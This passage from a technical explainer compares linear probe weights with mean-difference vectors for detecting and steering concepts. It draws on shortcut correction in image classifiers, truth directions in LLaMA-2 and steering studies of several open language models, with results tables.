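$$L = (\nabla_a f \cdot h)^2.$$

If $h$ is the wrong vector, a network can bring this penalty to zero and still use the shortcut. In the band-aid example, a network with gradient $(1, 1)$ has zero penalty when $h$ is the filter $(1, -1)$, even though a band-aid still raises its score by 1. When $h$ is the pattern $(1, 0)$, the penalty is 1.

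They tested the corrected networks on images that all contained the artificial feature. The table shows the accuracy on these images for the pattern and the best result from four kinds of linear classifier.

| Network | Brightness: uncorrected | Best classifier | Pattern | Timestamp: uncorrected | Best classifier | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
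| ResNet-50 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.46 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Vision transformer | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The pattern's largest advantage was on VGG-16 with timestamps, where it raised accuracy from 0.28 to 0.69 and lowered accuracy on clean images only from 0.82 to 0.80. The timestamp's share of the relevance fell from 0.62 to 0.26 with the pattern and to 0.54 with the best classifier. The accuracies are better evidence than these shares, which Pahde and colleagues computed with LRP, one of the methods criticised in 2017.

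Elsewhere the advantage was small, and on the vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, the pattern did about as well as the best classifier. For real band-aids in the skin-lesion images, the choice of vector hardly affected accuracy on any of the four networks. The uncorrected networks already reached accuracies of 0.75 to 0.83 with band-aids pasted in, so there was less to correct.

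### Truth directions in language models

Researchers use the same two kinds of vector in language models. A model's hidden state, also called its activations, is a vector of several thousand numbers for each word or word fragment. A probe is a linear classifier that detects a concept from this state, and steering means adding a vector to the state to change the model's output.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, studied how Meta's LLaMA-2 models represent true and false statements. They argued that logistic regression can miss the truth direction because its weight vector tilts to reduce interference from features that overlap with truth. They proposed using the difference between the average hidden states for true and false statements instead.

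This is the distractor argument, but Marks and Tegmark cite neither Haufe and colleagues nor the 2017 papers. The identity derived above connects their argument to that earlier work, but there is no evidence that the earlier work influenced them.

In tests on other kinds of statement, the mean difference detected truth less accurately than logistic regression in the smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, and about as well in the models with 13 and 70 billion. To test steering, Marks and Tegmark used statements about the meanings of Spanish words, adding each direction to the hidden states of false statements and subtracting it from those of true ones. An effect of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model labeled false statements true as confidently as it normally labels true ones, or labeled true statements false as confidently as it normally labels false ones.

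| Training statements | Model | False to true: logistic regression | Mean difference | True to false: logistic regression | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations of cities | 13B | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.19 | 0.90 |
| | 70B | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| The same, with negations | 13B | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.97 |
| | 70B | 0.61 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 13B | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.53 |
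| | 70B | 0.54 | 0.66 | 1.02 | 1.03 |

The mean difference was far more effective in the 13-billion model, but the gap was much smaller in the larger model. Part of the gap may come from the size of the push. Marks and Tegmark scaled each vector so that, according to its own probe, it moved the average false statement to the average true one. For logistic regression, this gives the projection of the mean difference onto the weight vector, which is shorter than the mean difference unless the two vectors point the same way. In the band-aid example, the push would be $(0.5, -0.5)$ for logistic regression and $(1, 0)$ for the mean difference.

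A strong steering effect also doesn't prove that a vector represents truth. Marks and Tegmark computed another mean-difference vector from non-factual text with likely and unlikely endings. It shifted the 13-billion-parameter model toward treating false statements as true, with an effect of 0.70, although probes trained on that text were poor at detecting truth overall. Truth and likelihood had a correlation of 0.95 in the Spanish test statements, so a likelihood vector could produce much the same effect as a truth vector.

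Adding negated statements to the training data reduces this kind of confusion. "Paris is not in France" is false even though "France" is a likely word there, so likelihood no longer correlates with truth. The negations increased the mean difference's effect in every column of the table for the city statements.

### Between the probe and the mean difference

The benchmark *AxBench* (2025) includes mean differences among its steering methods. According to *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026), the AxBench results show that probes and mean differences can detect a concept equally well but have different effects when used to intervene.

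Sadeghi and Becker compared a whole series of directions between the two, and controlled the size of the push. Their directions are proportional to

$$(\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_0),$$

where $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance of the hidden states within each group. A small $\lambda$ gives a filter that cancels distractors, and a very large one gives the mean difference. Adding $\lambda I$ to the covariance has the same effect as adding independent noise, which turned the filter towards the signal in the two-number example.

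Unlike Marks and Tegmark, they cite the covariance formula of Haufe and colleagues and apply it to the filter $w = \Sigma_W^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$. The total covariance of the hidden states is

$$\Sigma = \Sigma_W + p(1-p)(\mu_1 - \mu_0)(\mu_1 - \mu_0)^T,$$

so $\Sigma w$ is a multiple of $\mu_1 - \mu_0$. The best linear discriminant and the mean difference are therefore a filter and its own pattern.

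They tested LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B on two concepts, the truthfulness of answers and the sentiment of reviews. For steering, they pushed along each direction until the model's predictions on neutral sentences had changed by the same small amount, then measured the effect on the concept. The ranges below cover the three models.

| | Best detector | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|
| Detection, both concepts (AUROC) | 0.96–0.98 | 0.60–0.89 |
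| Steering towards truthful answers, relative to the mean difference | 0.21–0.64 | 1 |
| Steering towards positive sentiment, relative to the mean difference | 0.99–1.11 | 1 |

In all six combinations of model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best direction for detection was. The same was true in 59 of 60 cases when the comparison was repeated at ten depths in each model.

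The mean difference was not always the best direction for steering. For sentiment, a direction between the two steered 27% to 56% more strongly. Most of that gain depended on using different texts for detection and steering. When the texts matched, the gain disappeared in two models and shrank in the third. For truthfulness in Gemma, however, matching the texts made the mean difference steer more weakly than the direction near the best detector. Sadeghi and Becker found that Gemma's mean difference has a large component that helps neither detection nor steering.

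All of these directions come from formulas rather than trained probes. A trained logistic regression can learn a different direction when the hidden state has more dimensions than there are examples, so the percentages may not apply to ordinary probes.

### Where the probe's weights are the right choice

The weights are better for detecting a concept in data like the training data. In the band-aid example, if the lighting is normally distributed with a variance of 1, the filter $(1, -1)$ separates the two groups perfectly, while the mean difference uses only the first neuron and has an AUROC of 0.76. Pahde and colleagues also recommend filters for telling whether a concept is present, for example in a concept bottleneck model, which scores an input on a set of concepts and then classifies it from those scores.

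The weight vector's advantage can disappear when the data change, because the weights cancel the distractors of the training set. Correcting the mean difference for the covariance turns it into a discriminant filter, so Marks and Tegmark made this correction only when they tested on the same kind of statement. On other datasets they used the plain mean difference.

Researchers also have to transfer the two vectors between models differently. If a matrix $M$ maps hidden states of model A to those of model B, they multiply a steering vector $\delta$ by $M$, but they multiply a probe by the transpose of the matrix that maps B back to A. Sadeghi and Becker found that transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the target probe's above-chance performance, while transferred mean differences kept 44% to 93% of the target's steering effect. The maps fitted the concept texts less well than neutral text,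 which may explain some of the loss in steering.

One system can use both vectors. Sadeghi and Becker used the mean difference to steer models towards answering "I don't know" to factual questions. The models then abstained on 18 to 44 percentage points more of the questions they had answered wrongly and inconsistently, but they also lost some correct answers. Steering only on questions that a probe had flagged reduced that loss from 7 points to 2 in LLaMA and from 3 to 0.8 in Qwen, while keeping 65% and 84% of the additional abstentions, respectively. In Gemma, the loss was already below 1 point, and the probe barely reduced it.
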